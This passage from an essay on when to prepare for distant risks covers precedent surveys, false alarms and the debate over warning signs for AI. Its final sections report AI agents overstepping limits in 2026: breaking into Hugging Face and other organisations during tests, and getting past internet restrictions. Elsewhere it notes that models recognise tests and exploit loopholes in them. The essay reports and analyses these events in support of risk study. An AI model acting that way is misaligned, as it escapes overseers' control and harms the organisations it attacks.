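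For comparison, Korzekwa also scored Szilárd at 7.24 and Asilomar at 5.70. None of the leads scored higher than Szilárd, and eleven scored higher than Asilomar. The highest-scoring lead was Alexander Fleming's warning about antibiotic resistance, at 7.11. AI Impacts gives the average score as 5.6, but that seems to include the two comparison cases. The 19 scored leads average 5.5. Korzekwa couldn't find enough information to score the twentieth, a 2006 conference on codes that quantum computers can't break.

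He thought six cases deserved further study, including the treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons, preparations for solar storms that could wreck power grids, and efforts to save the Cavendish banana from a fungus. The lowest-ranked cases, such as the Moscow–Washington hotline and Clair Patterson's campaign against leaded petrol, were mostly responses to a problem that already existed.

The average rating for feedback was 3.8, and no case got more than 7. Even people who seemed to be preparing without feedback had usually learned something as they went. Before Katrina, planners could study earlier hurricanes, and the Swiss, who planned to hold out in the Alps if invaded, could see which weapons and tactics worked in other countries' wars. AI Impacts suggests two interpretations. Feedback may be available almost everywhere, in which case people preparing for advanced AI should expect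 some too, or AI may be unusual because people will get only one attempt at controlling it.

The survey can't show which reading is right, because Korzekwa didn't rate AI safety work. Feedback is also easier to find in a finished case, because historians know which clues turned out to matter. And the planners learned from events of the same kind as the one they feared, whereas today's AI models may be a poor guide to later ones.

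The scores are very uncertain. Korzekwa also gave each case a low and a high estimate, and the high one was on average 80% larger than the low one. More than half the cases could have scored higher than Szilárd on their high estimates. The weights also affect the conclusions. AI Impacts says the cases fell short mainly on feedback and years in advance, but acknowledges in a footnote that years in advance had the highest average rating of all seven criteria. The cases lost so many points on it only because it carried almost half the weight.

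A larger problem is that the scores measure how closely a case resembles AI safety work, not whether anyone succeeded, so a survey of this kind could show that such efforts are rare but not how often they work.

### A second look at penicillin

*Alexander Fleming, Antibiotic Resistance, and Relevant Lessons for the Mitigation of Risk* (Stewart, 2023) examines the survey's most promising example. Fleming warned in his 1945 Nobel lecture that people who took too little penicillin would breed resistant bacteria. Korzekwa believed that the first documented cases of resistance came more than twenty years later, but Stewart found that researchers had seen resistant infections in 1942, during early clinical trials.

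If Korzekwa gave the case the 9.6 that goes with twenty years' notice, changing this to the rating for no notice lowers the composite score by

$$(9.6 - 2.75) \times \frac{20}{44} \approx 3.1$$

The best lead in the survey would then score about 4.0, almost the same as the Moscow–Washington hotline. But resistance spread gradually, so it has no obvious arrival date. Stewart thinks the late 1960s is a reasonable choice, because by then more than 80% of infections with the common bacterium *Staphylococcus aureus* resisted penicillin, and companies were finding new antibiotics more slowly. On that view Fleming was more than twenty years early after all.

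Fleming's prediction was also easier to make than a prediction about AI. Scientists had already bred resistant bacteria in the laboratory, and natural selection explained why resistance developed. In 1947 the British health minister told Parliament that the experts he had consulted were unanimous about the danger. Fleming still had to guess that pills would replace injections and that patients would misuse them. In 1944 another doctor had seen less danger of resistance because patients couldn't treat themselves with penicillin.

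Governments at first acted quickly to restrict antibiotics. Britain limited sales of penicillin in 1947, and by 1953 American regulators allowed antibiotics only on prescription. But in 1949 researchers discovered that antibiotics made farm animals grow faster. The United States licensed feed containing antibiotics in 1951 and Britain followed in 1953, although one member of Parliament asked "whether we have all gone mad". Britain partly banned antibiotics in feed only after a government report in 1969. Antibiotic-resistant infections now contribute to more than 35,000 deaths a year in the United States.

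Fleming was right and people listened to him, but the protection still weakened within six years, once there was money to be made. That is a more useful lesson for risk institutions than how early he gave his warning. Hardly anyone studied resistance in the 1950s, because new antibiotics kept arriving. The bacteriologist Mary Barber had tested restrictions on antibiotic use within a hospital, but her work went largely unnoticed, and nobody seems to have measured resistance outside hospitals until 1957. A small institute with steady funding could have monitored it.

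### Two institutes for a machine that never came

Fleming's danger did at least arrive. The Foresight Institute and the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology (CRN) both prepared for machines that still don't exist.

Eric Drexler founded Foresight in 1986 with Christine Peterson and James Bennett. In a book published that year, he described "assemblers", tiny machines that would bond atoms into almost any stable pattern. He later developed the idea into atomically precise manufacturing, in which a "nanofactory" would use common materials to build large objects cheaply from very small parts. It could also build more nanofactories.

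Open Philanthropy, an American grant-making organisation, reviewed the risks. A nanofactory might let a country or a terrorist group mass-produce new weapons, or make centrifuges for enriching uranium much easier to build. The best-known fear is that self-copying machines would consume the Earth's resources ("grey goo"), but Drexler says this couldn't happen by accident because someone would have to design such machines on purpose.

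The Foresight Institute was careful about predicting dates. *Paths, Pioneers, and Progress*, a book chapter on its website, calls the timetable for nanotechnology "unpredictable". The institute has awarded the Feynman Prize for advances in the field since 1993, and it offers $250,000 to the first people who build both a working robotic arm and a simple calculating device at the nanometre scale. It also helped produce a technical roadmap that was due in 2006 and came out in January 2008.

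Mike Treder and Chris Phoenix founded CRN in December 2002, and they were much more definite. Treder (2008), in *CRN at Five Years Old*, compares their original forecast for the nanofactory with a revised one:

| Forecast made | Might exist | Likely to exist | Almost certain to exist |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2003 | By 2010 | By 2015 | By 2020 |
| About 2008 | By 2010–2015 | By 2015–2020 | By 2020–2025 |

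After five years of work, the nanofactory was still about as far away as it had been at the start. All the dates in the table have now passed, and nobody has built a nanofactory.

The founders weren't always so sure. According to The Kurzweil Library's *Molecular Manufacturing* (2003), Phoenix thought the technology might take only ten years, but he saw "very little doubt" only that it would arrive within thirty. Treder called a 15-year wait "arguably optimistic" in ScienceBlog's *Scenario series depicts nanotech revolution*, which announced eight CRN scenarios about the arrival of nanofactories.

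CRN also published a list of thirty studies that it thought researchers should begin at once, and in 2005 it organised more than fifty experts to examine the social effects of the technology. It opposed a moratorium and instead proposed giving many people access to nanofactories with built-in limits on what they could make. Treder was proud of this plan, but he wrote that if CRN couldn't establish that the matter was urgent, its other positions might be of only academic interest for a long time.

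Treder thought CRN was winning the argument, because mainstream scientists had moved from saying "never" to "perhaps around 2030 or so". Open Philanthropy later found no such convergence. Britain's Royal Society had seen no evidence in the scientific literature that such machines were possible. The US National Academy of Sciences found no specific flaw in Drexler's calculations, but it didn't think anyone could reliably predict what such a system would eventually be able to do. The US government was spending more than $1.5 billion a year on nanotechnology by 2015, but none of it went to a focused effort to build what Drexler had described.

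Drexler and Phoenix told Open Philanthropy that a dangerous form of atomically precise manufacturing might be developed in less than a decade if people invested enough and agreed on how to build it. Neither condition has been met, so the forecast hasn't been proved wrong. But it is of little use to someone deciding when to found an institute, because it doesn't include the probability that the conditions will be met.

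Open Philanthropy's interviews also suggest that preparation could have waited. The interviewees thought a dangerous advance would be very unlikely to surprise anyone watching the field closely, unless a government ran a secret programme. AI already had a technical research agenda for reducing its risks, but Drexler knew of none for this technology. Policy research might have had little effect while scientists still disagreed about whether the technology was possible.

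Lewis (2009) suggested holding a meeting like Asilomar once self-replicating nanotechnology was imminent. Until then, the plan would require little more than somebody watching the technology's progress to know when to call the meeting. One or two people could do this, which is close to the small effort that Hanson accepts for any distant problem.

In 2013 Foresight had revenue of $814,135. A sister organisation it had set up in 1991 took in $2,194, and Open Philanthropy could give no figures for CRN. Foresight now also works on AI, biotechnology, neurotechnology and space, and Yudkowsky's institute changed its purpose too. An organisation can therefore outlast the forecast it was built on and use its people and donors for something else, as we would expect from Ord's case for capacity building, though its survival doesn't show that the new work is good.

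CRN's forecast was bad even by the standards of 2003, when most scientists thought a nanofactory was impossible or many decades away. The founders could have made a better case for a small institute by claiming only a 5% chance of nanofactories within twenty years. The lack of nanofactories today would not discredit that claim, but the founders would have found it harder to persuade anyone that the matter was urgent.

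### A famine and a software bug

The biologist Paul Ehrlich made a similar mistake about timing on a much larger scale. In *The Population Bomb* (1968), he predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s. Famines killed many people in that decade, but far fewer than he predicted. AI Impacts classes the book as a case of action on a "highly dubious" prediction, made only five to ten years ahead, and gives it a score of 5.99. That is higher than Asilomar's score, which shows that the score has little to do with whether a prediction was right.

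The Year 2000 problem, or Y2K, is harder to judge. Many computer programs stored only the last two digits of the year, so in 2000 they might behave as if it were 1900. Companies and governments spent years repairing them, and very little went wrong when 2000 arrived. That could mean the repairs worked, or that the danger had been small all along.

Korzekwa considered Y2K as a case of early preparation and gave it 5.76, while a European study of ignored warnings named it as a possible false alarm for future study, according to edie's *Precautionary principle important for decision-makers, new research shows*. Comparing organisations that prepared thoroughly with those that did little would help show whether the repairs were needed. But an organisation that did nothing could still benefit when its software suppliers and its bank fixed their own systems, so a lack of problems there in January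 2000 wouldn't prove that the repairs had been unnecessary.

A single label probably doesn't fit Y2K, because preparing for it involved thousands of separate decisions. A bank that repaired its interest calculations may have avoided a disaster, while a firm that replaced working equipment just in case may have wasted its money. Y2K is also weak evidence about AI, because everyone knew exactly when the problem would arrive and engineers could set a computer's clock forward to see what broke. AI Impacts also notes that the problem was easy to fix, even for people who started late.

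### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

The doubtful cases so far have been warnings that people may have taken too seriously, but people have also ignored warnings that turned out to be right. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings*, published in 2001, collects such cases for 14 hazards. Of these, radiation had injured people by 1896, asbestos drew a credible warning in 1898, and the gases that damage the ozone layer drew a warning in 1974. The editors asked each contributor to identify when the first credible warning came, describe what the authorities did about it, and judge those decisions by what people knew at the time.

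All 14 dangers in the volume were real, so it can't show how often early warnings are right. Suppose experts issue 1,000 warnings and 50 prove correct. A book about ten of those 50 would make early warnings look reliable, even though 95% of them were wrong. The editors saw this gap and invited industry representatives to submit examples of needless precaution, but received none they thought suitable.

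The agency returned to the question in a second volume in 2013, which had 20 case studies, according to IISD (2013). Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter of that volume, collected 88 cases that somebody had described as needless regulation. They accepted a case only if regulators had actually imposed a measure and scientists later had at least "high confidence", meaning 67% or more, that the suspected risk was absent. Four cases passed. The chapter's full list adds up as follows:

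| Hansen and Tickner's verdict | Cases | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 | 32% | Damage to the ozone layer |
| Scientists haven't settled it | 32 | 36% | Mobile phones |
| Regulators never acted | 11 | 13% | The measles vaccine and autism |
| Critics looked at only one of several risks | 7 | 8% | Nuclear power |
| Reducing one risk would raise another | 6 | 7% | Nitrites in cured meat |
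| False alarm | 4 | 5% | Swine flu in 1976 |

The other three false alarms were a 1977 rule on labelling the sweetener saccharin, American reluctance to allow irradiated food, and a 1971 decision to plant extra maize in case a crop disease returned.

The 28 real risks on the list include global warming, PCBs and the link between second-hand smoke and lung cancer. Critics had presented concern about all three as overreaction. Hansen and Tickner say some industries recruited experts to cast doubt on any danger linked to their products. Anyone who says a past alarm was needless should therefore have to show evidence that there was no danger.

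The figure of four is much less informative because it depends heavily on how a false alarm is defined. If all the unsettled cases turned out to be harmless, there would be 36 false alarms out of 88, or 41%. The 11 cases in which regulators never acted can also be false alarms in the ordinary sense. For example, no government withdrew the measles vaccine, but parents in Britain who feared it caused autism stopped vaccinating their children, and large studies found no link. Counting all 11 would bring the total to 47, or 53%, which is an upper limit because some of these cases may have been real dangers.

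Proving that something is safe is also much harder than leaving the question open. Hansen and Tickner mention that the international agency that classifies causes of cancer had classified only one substance as "probably not carcinogenic to humans". By this standard CRN's warnings don't count as a false alarm either, since no government acted on them and nobody has shown that nanofactories are impossible.

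Neither 5% nor 53% measures how often precaution is a mistake, because most of the cases came from four works whose authors picked examples to make a point. These included books with titles about health scares and false alarms. People don't usually complain about a precaution that obviously worked, and they may forget minor ones that didn't. Hansen and Tickner show convincingly that many well-known complaints about over-regulation are wrong, but they go too far in concluding that "fear of false positives is misplaced".

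Cambridge Network's *The perils of precaution* reports critics' view that the precautionary principle, the idea that regulators should act before they have proof of harm, is a blunt instrument used against new technologies. The agency's study doesn't answer this criticism for distant dangers, because most of the hazards it covers were already in use or close at hand. Asbestos was already in people's lungs, and the maize disease threatened the next harvest. The study gives good reason to act on early signs of harm, but it provides almost no evidence about whether to act on forecasts of a machine that doesn't exist.

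Korzekwa's survey also has a selection problem. Friends and colleagues are likely to suggest the dramatic cases they remember, and a successful precaution is easy to forget because nothing happened afterwards. To find a true success rate, someone would have to collect warnings without knowing how they turned out, for instance by taking every warning published in a particular journal in a particular year and following each for fifty years.

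### What each mistake costs

Without a success rate, a planner can still ask how likely a danger has to be before preparation is worth its cost. As before, $p$ is the probability that the danger is real and $r$ the fraction of it that preparation would remove, but $L$ is now the loss in money. Preparing at a cost of $C$ is worthwhile if

$$p > \frac{C}{rL}$$

The swine flu alarm of 1976 led to a costly vaccination programme against a pandemic that never came. In January, twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill with a new virus similar to the one that had killed at least 40 million people in 1918 and 1919. One soldier died. President Ford asked Congress for $135 million to vaccinate the whole country, and about 40 million people were vaccinated. The government stopped the programme because of reports that the vaccine might cause a rare nerve disease. By mid-December it knew of 107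 cases of the disease, six of them fatal.

By Hansen and Tickner's figures, the government's costs, including lawsuits, came to roughly $224 million. The pandemic of 1968 had cost the country $3.9 billion and 33,000 lives, and the one in 1957 had cost $7 billion and 70,000 lives. Suppose the vaccine would have prevented half the loss from a pandemic like that of 1968. Then

$$p > \frac{224}{0.5 \times 3{,}900} \approx 0.11$$

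The programme would have been worth repeating even if seven out of every eight alarms were false. For a pandemic as costly as the one in 1957, fourteen out of fifteen could be false. The losses include deaths only at their economic cost, so someone who valued lives more highly would accept more false alarms. Vaccinating all 200 million Americans would have cost more and harmed more people, so fewer false alarms would have been acceptable.

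One adviser suggested making the vaccine and storing it until there was a clearer sign of a pandemic, which would have avoided nearly all the injuries and lawsuits. Other officials rejected the idea because distributing the vaccine would take too long. In 1957, only about a quarter of the doses had reached people before the big outbreaks. An early research institute is more like the stockpile than the mass vaccination, because it costs little, harms few people if the danger is absent, and may be slow to have an effect if the danger is real.

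Foresight's 2013 revenue, multiplied by forty years, comes to about $33 million, which gives a rough idea of what such an institute costs. If we assume, using invented figures, that a nanotechnology disaster would cost $1 trillion and an institute would prevent one thousandth of that loss, the institute would save $1 billion. A donor could then pay for 30 institutes, each devoted to a different danger of that size, and still prevent more loss than the institutes cost if only one of the dangers was real.

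The estimate of one part in a thousand is the weak point. If the institute prevented only one part in a hundred thousand, it would save $10 million, so it wouldn't be worth $33 million even if the disaster were certain. A donor can tolerate many false alarms, but only from institutes that would really help if they turned out to be right. Most arguments about whether concern is premature are about $p$, but people have far less evidence about $r$.

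The calculation also assumes that the thirtieth warning works as well as the first. Suppose instead that each false alarm makes the next warning 10% less effective, because fewer people listen. With $k$ false alarms before the real one, the donor breaks even only if

$$1{,}000 \times 0.9^{k} \geq 33\,(k+1)$$

where both sides are in millions of dollars. The largest $k$ that satisfies this is nine, compared with 29 if nobody loses trust. An institute that studies a danger quietly uses up little trust if it is wrong. One that tells the public a nanofactory is almost certain by 2020 uses up much more, and other people's warnings may suffer for it too.

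The European Environment Agency argues that the costs of prevention are easier to notice than the harm from doing nothing, because the costs usually come soon and fall on someone in particular, while the harm is spread out and comes later. This is true of a factory that has to pay for a filter, but not of a ban on a new technology, where the main loss may be benefits that nobody ever sees. If the biologists of 1974 had made their moratorium permanent, no one could have counted the people who went without medicines that were never invented.

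## Whether a clear warning will come in time

A donor who can't tell how likely a danger is may prefer to wait until that is clearer. Hanson's case for waiting depends on a clear sign of trouble arriving in time. If he is right, an institute that opens decades ahead gains little, but if the sign comes late or never, the people who waited can't recover the lost time.

The rule for the latest safe start can be extended to include the warning. Write $W$ for the date of the signal and $R$ for the years people take to respond to it. With $P$ for the years of preparation and $A$ for the arrival date, as before, waiting is safe only if

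$$W + R + P \le A$$

If preparation takes ten years and the response takes two, the signal has to come at least twelve years before the danger. It also has to convince people who weren't already worried, because otherwise the response could take a very long time.

### Smoke that people can argue about

Yudkowsky (2017), in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, argued that no clear warning will come for AGI. He started from a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley asked eight groups of three students to complete a questionnaire in a room that began to fill with smoke. Five groups neither reacted to the smoke nor reported it, even when it was thick enough to make them cough. In later versions, a student who was alone responded 75% of the time, but a student sitting with two actors who pretended not to care responded only 10% of the time.

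If three students each had a 75% chance of responding and took no notice of one another, at least one of them would respond in

$$1 - 0.25^3 \approx 98\%$$

of groups. In the experiment, only three groups out of eight did, or 38%. Yudkowsky's explanation is that nobody wants to look frightened, so each student tries to seem calm while glancing at the others, who are also trying to seem calm.

He thinks a fire alarm gets people out of the building because it removes this embarrassment. An alarm is weaker evidence of a fire than smoke under a door, since most alarms are false. But everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody looks foolish for leaving. He argues that signs of AGI will always be like the smoke, because people will be able to disagree about what they mean.

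One reason a clear warning may not come in time is that an impressive result can show either that AI has advanced or that the task was easier than people thought. Some people had expected a computer to need something close to general intelligence to become world chess champion. When IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, it used methods that were little use for anything else, so people learned mostly about chess. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat leading Go players, used more general methods. Yudkowsky took it more seriously, but he admitted that he didn't know whether it meant artificial general intelligence was ten years away.

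Yudkowsky also doubted that experts would see AGI coming. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and two years later they flew. In 1939 Fermi was 90% confident that uranium couldn't sustain a chain reaction, three years before he ran the first one himself. People outside the leading project know even less, and when AGI arrives depends on what the best-informed people can do. Yudkowsky chose these two cases to make his point, so they don't show how often experts are surprised. Fermi's case is still a useful example of what acting without an alarm involves, because Szilárd was campaigning for secrecy that year on account of the remaining 10% chance.

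Yudkowsky once asked a panel of famous AI researchers, most of whom agreed that AGI was very far off, to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI couldn't do within two years. After a silence, two of them answered. One was confident that programs wouldn't reach 80% or 90% on Winograd schemas, which test whether a program can work out what a pronoun refers to. Programs then scored 50% to 60%, and within months a new method had reached about 70%. The prediction had not been proven wrong, but Yudkowsky thought people who hesitate to make predictions about the next two years shouldn't be confident about the next ten.

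A reader of the essay compared the problem to rolling a 20-sided die until it shows a 1. The expected number of rolls remaining is 20 at the start and still 20 just before the 1 comes up. If AGI depends on a single discovery of this kind, nobody will get any warning, whereas the small steps that Hanson expects would give some. Yudkowsky answers that nobody knows how many steps there are, so each breakthrough leaves people just as uncertain as before.

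Some of his predictions can now be checked. He listed three things that leading scientists had said would convince them AGI was near. One was an AI that seemed smart in conversation, which he expected only once AGI existed. ChatGPT arguably passed that test in 2022, and governments founded institutes in response, although people still argue about how close AGI is. He also expected that it would become acceptable to say AGI might be ten years away only when the signs were blatant, very shortly before the end. The median Metaculus forecast is now less than ten years away, so either the end is very near or he underestimated how early people would be willing to speak up.

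### Concern without an alarm

Grace (2021) agreed with about half of Yudkowsky's essay, but not with his account of fire alarms. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, people sitting with calm actors stayed in the room even though an alarm was also ringing. In another film, people who heard an alarm waited until someone in a high-visibility vest told them to leave. She thinks alarms work mostly by waking people who are asleep, or because an authority has decided in advance that everyone must leave.

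She argues more broadly that people usually escape dangers without an alarm. One person asks whether anyone else can smell something, another goes to look, and concern grows as they compare what they find. Embarrassment slows this down but doesn't stop it. A few scientists were the first to worry about the ozone layer, and a 1976 report by the US National Academy of Sciences then led several countries to ban the gases responsible. Concern about recombinant DNA also spread from a few people, without any event that settled the matter.

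Grace doubts that even Hiroshima worked as an alarm. Everyone could see that nuclear weapons were real, but it wasn't obvious what to do about them, and the United States bombed Nagasaki three days later, before Japan had surrendered. So even when an event makes a danger unmistakable, people can still disagree about how to respond.

She concedes that the gradual process isn't obviously good enough for AI. Her reply shows that people can act without an alarm, but not that they act fast enough. Whether they do depends on how soon the danger arrives. The biologists who met at Asilomar could take their time because they had themselves stopped the experiments.

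Later research on bystanders also limits how far the smoke experiment applies. According to *Bystanders and the Murder of George Floyd*, a meta-analysis found that the presence of others doesn't discourage people from helping in violent or dangerous emergencies, and may even encourage them. Security camera footage of public violence in three countries showed at least one bystander intervening in nine out of ten incidents. People can see what is wrong in a street fight, whereas the students could tell themselves that the smoke was steam. Yudkowsky's argument is therefore strongest while the signs of danger are ambiguous, and an AI accident with obvious victims might get a quicker response than he expected.

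Grace also observes that when people build fire alarms, someone decides in advance how much smoke should set off the siren and what everyone must then do. Because there is no fire yet, that person can do this without embarrassment. She suggests writing cautious rules long before an emergency for the same reason. AI companies have since done something like this. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counts twelve companies that in 2025 published or updated safety frameworks, which describe how they plan to manage risks as their models become more capable. Some of these frameworks tie particular safeguards to particular abilities. But a company can also abandon its own commitments. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards (Semafor, *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*).

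### The evidence dilemma

Governments have to decide how much evidence to require before they act. The International AI Safety Reports, which governments commissioned after a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England, call this the "evidence dilemma". Rules based on thin evidence may prove useless or unnecessary. But the first report, as quoted in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), says that waiting for better evidence could leave society unprepared, or "even make mitigation impossible" if AI capabilities leap suddenly. The 2026 International AI Safety Report adds that acting too early may entrench measures that don't work.

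Collingridge described a similar difficulty for technology in general, but cars took decades to spread, while AI can change between the writing of a report and its publication. The first edition of the *International AI Safety Report* was finished on 5 December 2024 and published in January 2025. Between those dates, OpenAI announced results for a new model called o3. Bengio (2025) added a note to the report saying that o3 had made a breakthrough on a test of abstract reasoning that many experts, including himself, had thought out of reach.

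Model testing, the best source of early evidence, may also be getting less reliable. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, and exploit loopholes in the tests, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed before release. This is a serious problem for the government institutes founded to test models, since a model may pass only because it recognised the test.

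AI companies have sometimes acted without waiting for proof of danger. In 2025, several of them added extra safeguards to models they released because their tests couldn't rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. This reverses the usual burden of proof, since the developer takes precautions until evidence shows they are unnecessary. The approach works for safeguards that cost little, but it would be much harder to justify a ban on training on the same grounds.

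The dilemma is less severe for measures that produce evidence. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), in which researchers from around the world set out points of agreement, asks policymakers to set up reporting by the leading developers that would help scientists study the risks. Such reporting would create some unnecessary paperwork if the danger is absent, but if the danger is real, officials would find out sooner and already know whom to ask, which would shorten $R$. Like Collingridge's dilemma, the evidence dilemma is therefore a stronger argument against early bans than against early institutes.

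### From the event to the rule

A warning shot is a limited harmful event that shows a larger danger is real before the larger danger arrives. AI Impacts' *Examples of Warning Signs* (2023) uses a looser category, the "warning sign", which includes events that raise concern without doing any harm. These examples from its list show how long the response took:

| Event | Response | Delay |
|---|---|---|
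| Press exposes the Tuskegee syphilis study, 1972 | US law on research with human subjects, 1974 | Two years |
| Scientists discover the ozone hole, 1985 | Montreal Protocol, 1987 | Two years |
| Chernobyl reactor explodes, April 1986 | Two treaties on nuclear accidents, September 1986 | Five months |
| *Exxon Valdez* oil spill, 1989 | US Oil Pollution Act, 1990 | One year |
| Covid-19 pandemic, from 2019 | No significant change to rules on risky virus research | No response by December 2023 |

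Chernobyl produced two treaties within five months partly because the International Atomic Energy Agency already existed. It had nuclear experts and treaty lawyers, and both the Soviet Union and the Western powers were members. The fallout had also crossed borders, and nobody could seriously dispute where it came from. The treaties were only meant to make countries report accidents promptly and help one another afterwards. They didn't make reactors safer, so five months is a poor guide to how fast governments can agree on something harder.

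The two-year delay for the ozone layer leaves out most of the work, which came before the hole was discovered. Scientists had warned about the gases in 1974, so the full delay was 13 years. By 1985 a United Nations programme had spent years preparing an agreement, and chemical companies were developing substitutes. Without this preparation, the discovery of the hole might have led only to a conference instead of an agreement. If people have done most of $P$ before the warning comes, a short $R$ after it can be enough.

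Covid should have been an easy case for reform. Some scientists suspect that the virus escaped from a laboratory, and although the question is unsettled, even a small chance of that would seem to justify banning the riskiest experiments. The web essay *Will there be warning shots?*, published with Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book on superintelligence, points out that few researchers do such work and that society would lose little by stopping it. Yet in August 2025 the experiments were continuing largely unhindered around the world, and the argument over the virus's origin had made the subject more political.

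A warning can also lead to action against the wrong thing. In the late 1990s, mad cow disease and the cloning of Dolly the sheep helped turn European opinion against genetically modified crops, which led to an effective moratorium in the European Union. AI Impacts rates both events as having little relevance to the crops' risks. *Will there be warning shots?* gives the example of the September 2001 attacks, after which the United States overthrew the government of Iraq, a largely unrelated country, because some American officials already wanted to. Both cases suggest that after a shock, people adopt whatever plan is already available.

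AI Impacts chose events that activists had used to argue for policies, so its list can't show how often such events succeed. AI Impacts also says it read some of the sources only lightly. But in most of the successes, people could identify the cause and had a good idea of the remedy, such as double hulls for oil tankers. A company whose AI misbehaves may not know the cause or how to fix it.

### The incidents of 2026

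The first large test for AI came in July 2026. OpenAI was evaluating the hacking skills of its AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision, when the agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026), the attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, and OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out. Hugging Face had made the attack public on 16 July.

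On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests, some as early as April (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*). In September it disclosed a fourth incident. These breaches did far less damage than the disasters in the table. They were also ambiguous, because the agents had been given hacking tasks, so someone could blame the testers instead of the models.

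The companies responded within weeks. According to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, OpenAI said on 18 August that it had paused part of its reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for two weeks. It also held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had stopped outside tests of hacking ability and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

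In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the industry's pace and working towards global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the first of these, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match it, according to the Indian news agency ANI.

Another incident followed on 20 September, when an OpenAI agent in training got past limits on its internet access, as the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*. OpenAI stopped that training run and said it would pause all other work in which its most capable models use tools. According to Reuters, it also shelved the October release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

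The US government's main response came on 29 September, 80 days after the Hugging Face attack began, when President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that the accord covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company. The accord is voluntary and cannot be enforced in court.

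### Who was ready

Some of the responses relied on organisations that already existed. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, published an independent investigation of the Hugging Face attack on 26 August, 44 days after the attack ended. METR found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part, although the agents were supposed to be isolated from one another, and that the attack seemed mainly aimed at learning how the test was scored. Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, published a report the same day.

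The UK AI Security Institute, formerly the AI Safety Institute, had access to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. The Next Web reported in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* that, with some of the company's safeguards switched off, the model attacked simulated outside targets that nobody had asked it to attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for an earlier model. Testing institutes exist to give warnings like this one, which came from a simulation and harmed nobody. But Astra had already begun to reach customers when the results came out on 28 September.

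OpenAI also had a built alarm in Grace's sense. Its safety framework defines a "Critical" level of hacking ability, and on 1 September the company announced that Astra was its first model to reach that level. OpenAI gave only a small group access to the model's full abilities and began releasing a restricted version two days later. Reaching the threshold evidently led OpenAI to take precautions it had planned beforehand, though it didn't prevent the release.

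Much of the rest was improvised. No one had agreed in advance how long a company should pause after an incident, what it should fix first or who should decide when it could resume. Anthropic and OpenAI's promise to admit evaluators, the accord's auditors and a new channel for reporting AI incidents between the United States and China all date from September. According to Gizmodo, Trump put Jay Clayton in charge of a new "Super Intelligence Force" on 4 October. By contrast, legislators had finished New York's RAISE Act, a binding law on the most advanced models, before the July attack. It takes effect on 1 January 2027.

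### Whether the warnings worked

On a hopeful reading, people noticed a danger while it was still small and changed course. Companies in fierce competition gave up weeks of training, and one shelved a product because of its own test results, before it could harm a customer. Their leaders now openly ask for a slower pace, which the students in Yudkowsky's smoky room example would have been too embarrassed to do. This fits Grace's account well, since concern built up over several incidents and no single one settled the argument.

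On the other reading, the companies did what required little sacrifice. OpenAI's first pause ended well before the 20 September incident, so it hadn't fixed the underlying problem. Other laboratories kept going, and Google announced a new leading model, Gemini 4 Argon, on 30 September. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg had himself delayed a model over safety concerns, but he implied that the industry didn't need to slow down. Trump vowed never to "stifle" AI the day he signed the accord.

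A year earlier, *Will there be warning shots?* had predicted a weak response. It called the reaction to previous signs, such as models that lied or tried to escape in laboratory tests, "a collective shrug", and argued that each new attempt would seem like old news because it was only slightly worse than the last. The events of 2026 count against this argument, because the September incident drew a broader pause than the much larger attack in July.

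The essay's better argument is that AI developers can learn less from an accident than spacecraft engineers could. After a fire killed the three astronauts of Apollo 1 in 1967, engineers traced the probable cause to damaged wiring near a leaking coolant pipe, in a cabin full of pure oxygen. They understood every part of the spacecraft, so they could fix it, and six of the seven later missions that tried to land on the Moon succeeded. AI developers train their models instead of designing them part by part, and can't trace bad behaviour to its cause in this way. They can improve the barriers around a model after a break-in, as OpenAI has promised to do, but better barriers don't explain why the model tried to get out.

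The essay also warns that an accident with a weak AI may not turn people against building a stronger one. A company could even argue that a more capable model would have understood its limits better. The responses so far show little sign of that argument, but most concern security and oversight, and none commits anyone to stopping short of superintelligence.

Yudkowsky was therefore probably wrong that people would do little without an alarm, but he was right that the signs would remain open to argument. Several companies and two rival governments responded to ambiguous evidence in under three months, though mostly with measures they could later drop. The best-prepared parts of the response came from organisations founded before there was anything to investigate.

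Whether the warning came early enough depends on what people still have to do. Suppose founders had announced a new institute the day after the July attack and needed 29 months to bring in researchers, as CSER may have. The staff would start work in December 2028. If the first general AI system arrives in October 2032, the Metaculus median, they would have less than four years, which is enough time to train evaluators and write rules but not to do the kind of research that Dai feared might take a century.

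## What the early AI safety organisations did with their head start

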